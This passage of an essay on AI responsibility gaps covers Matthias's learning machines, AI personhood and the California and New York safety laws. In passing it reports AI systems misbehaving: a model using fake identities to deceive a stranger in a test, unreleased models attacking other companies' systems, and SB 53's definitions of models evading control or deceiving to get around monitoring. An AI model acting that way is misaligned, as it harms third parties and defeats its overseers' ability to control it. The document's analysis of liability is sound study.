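In 2004, philosophers were already debating who should be held responsible for a machine whose behavior nobody chose. Matthias argued that year in *The responsibility gap* that nobody should be held responsible for what some machines do.

He begins with the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently. With ordinary machines, we can use the operating manual to determine who had control. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

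A learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its way of walking and learns that galloping uses less battery power. One day it gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. Sony's engineers didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on. In another example, an elevator that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting.

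Matthias thinks better engineers could not have avoided such errors. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its makers can't inspect a neural network to see what it has learned, as they could with the explicit rules of an older program. Society must therefore either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" in which no one is responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

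He is right that a machine's maker may honestly not know what it will do, which Zuboff tends to overlook. But he requires too much control for responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the same demand when it traces the gap to users, developers and deployers lacking "complete control" of an AI agent. Riders don't have complete control of a horse, nor do drivers of a car on an icy road, but we still expect them to be careful.

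The same is true of prediction. Sony could have predicted that a heavy toy that tries out new gaits in homes with toddlers would eventually hit one, even if it couldn't have predicted which child or when. It could also have limited the toy's speed. In a footnote, Matthias allows that an elevator company might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly warning of the dangers. He adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. But an elevator that didn't learn would surely have been a safe alternative, with slightly longer waits.

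In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias found only one of four gaps, the one in culpability (whether anyone deserves blame). They add gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In Ruth's case, there is a gap in moral accountability if her pharmacist can't explain why the agent told her to leave. There would be a gap in public accountability if a public hospital ran the agent and citizens couldn't get an explanation from the hospital. There is a gap in active responsibility if the engineers think that preventing such things is somebody else's job.

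These distinctions help because a company can close some of the gaps but not others. Anthropic and AISI have done a good deal to explain what Mythos 5 did, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem. Bureaucracies and corporations already spread decisions over so many people that each can have a legitimate excuse, as the agents of Steinbeck's bank did. AI makes this worse by adding more companies to the chain and making the machine's part harder to explain. They worry mainly that the more easily designers, operators and regulators can avoid blame, the less reason these people have to prevent the next accident.

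Other philosophers have proposed ways to live with the gap or close it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places them between "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the gap is unavoidable, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Zuboff is closer to the deflationists because she is confident that democracies can control what people have made, though she would object that their institutions have failed to act for twenty years.

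Trystan Goetze's proposal of vicarious responsibility suits her theory best. A mother whose son breaks a neighbor's window will usually apologize and pay for the glass, although she didn't throw the ball and may have told him not to. Goetze thinks the makers of autonomous systems can be morally entangled in a similar way with what those systems do. If so, the AI company owes Ruth something even if it passes every test of foresight and care. Zuboff could accept this without pretending the company chose the agent's goal. But vicarious responsibility wouldn't justify the anger she directs at Google's founders, since we don't usually condemn a mother for a window her son broke.

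According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, John Danaher suggests that a gap is sometimes welcome because it can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices, as when doctors must decide which of two patients gets the last bed. This argument has some merit for hospitals in a disaster, but it doesn't apply to Ruth, because nobody at the chain faced a tragic choice, only the cost of a clerk.

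*The Accountability Horizon* also cites evidence that ordinary people already divide responsibility between humans and AI systems. That would help explain why a company would say "the AI did it", since people may then shift some of the blame from the company to a system that can't bear the consequences.

### Whether to make the agent a person

Some people propose to fill the gap by giving AI systems legal personhood, so that an injured customer could sue the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite." It describes a scenario in which people come to trust a particular AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep trusting it after its owner has gone. If the system or the world then changed, they would have nobody to complain to.

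Pope Leo XIV spoke against AI personhood at the Vatican on October 30, 2026, to an audience that included AI scientists. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his warning that such personhood could hide what people are responsible for and leave anyone harmed confronting "a faceless entity." In the Italian text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he says that AI's future is not predetermined, and that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

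Most of this is consistent with Zuboff's argument. Legal personhood for agents would write into law the excuse she objects to, that the machine is responsible and not the people behind it. The drugstore chain could register its agent as a person, put $1,000 in the agent's bank account and tell Ruth to sue the agent instead of the company.

The objection is much weaker when there is no company left to sue. Courts have handled a similar problem in shipping for centuries. If a shipowner is abroad and refuses to pay his crew, a court can seize the ship and sell it to cover their wages. American law treats the ship itself as the defendant without assuming it has feelings, and the crew can still sue the owner if they can find him. A legislature could treat an abandoned agent that holds money the same way. The pope worries that the agent would replace the company as defendant, so the legislature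 would have to make sure the company could still be sued too.

### Laws that don't depend on intention

The law can also hold a company liable for harm it never intended. In much of the United States, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong its cage was, because they chose to keep it.

California and New York have begun to impose duties on AI developers that likewise don't depend on the developer's intentions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it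 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

SB 53 describes harms that an agent might do on its own. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Legislators described the conduct and gave duties to the company that made the model, evidently without needing to settle whether a model can intend to steal.

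These duties also make it harder to use ignorance as an excuse. A company that has to assess its models will learn things about them that it might have preferred not to know. After reporting an incident, it can't say it was surprised by the next one of the same kind. If it keeps running the model, it endorses the risk, even though it never chose the goal.

But under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it against its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The fake identities in AISI's test deceived a stranger, and nobody was physically hurt, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report them.

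The employees' fears in Mills's report concern models that the public can't use. A law that applied only when a company released a model wouldn't cover them, and unreleased models have already attacked other companies' systems. SB 53 does require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Anthropic seems to accept the principle, since its spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

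Zuboff would find all this too modest. She complains in her Carr Center post that the United States leads in the absence of laws to oversee such activities, and neither state's act limits what AI companies may do with personal data. The acts also do very little for Ruth, because they target catastrophes and the developers of the most powerful models, and neither gives an injured customer a new right to sue. Ruth would have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability case against the chain or the AI company. Her lawyers would need the agent's records to show what the companies could have foreseen and how little it would have cost to have a clerk check.
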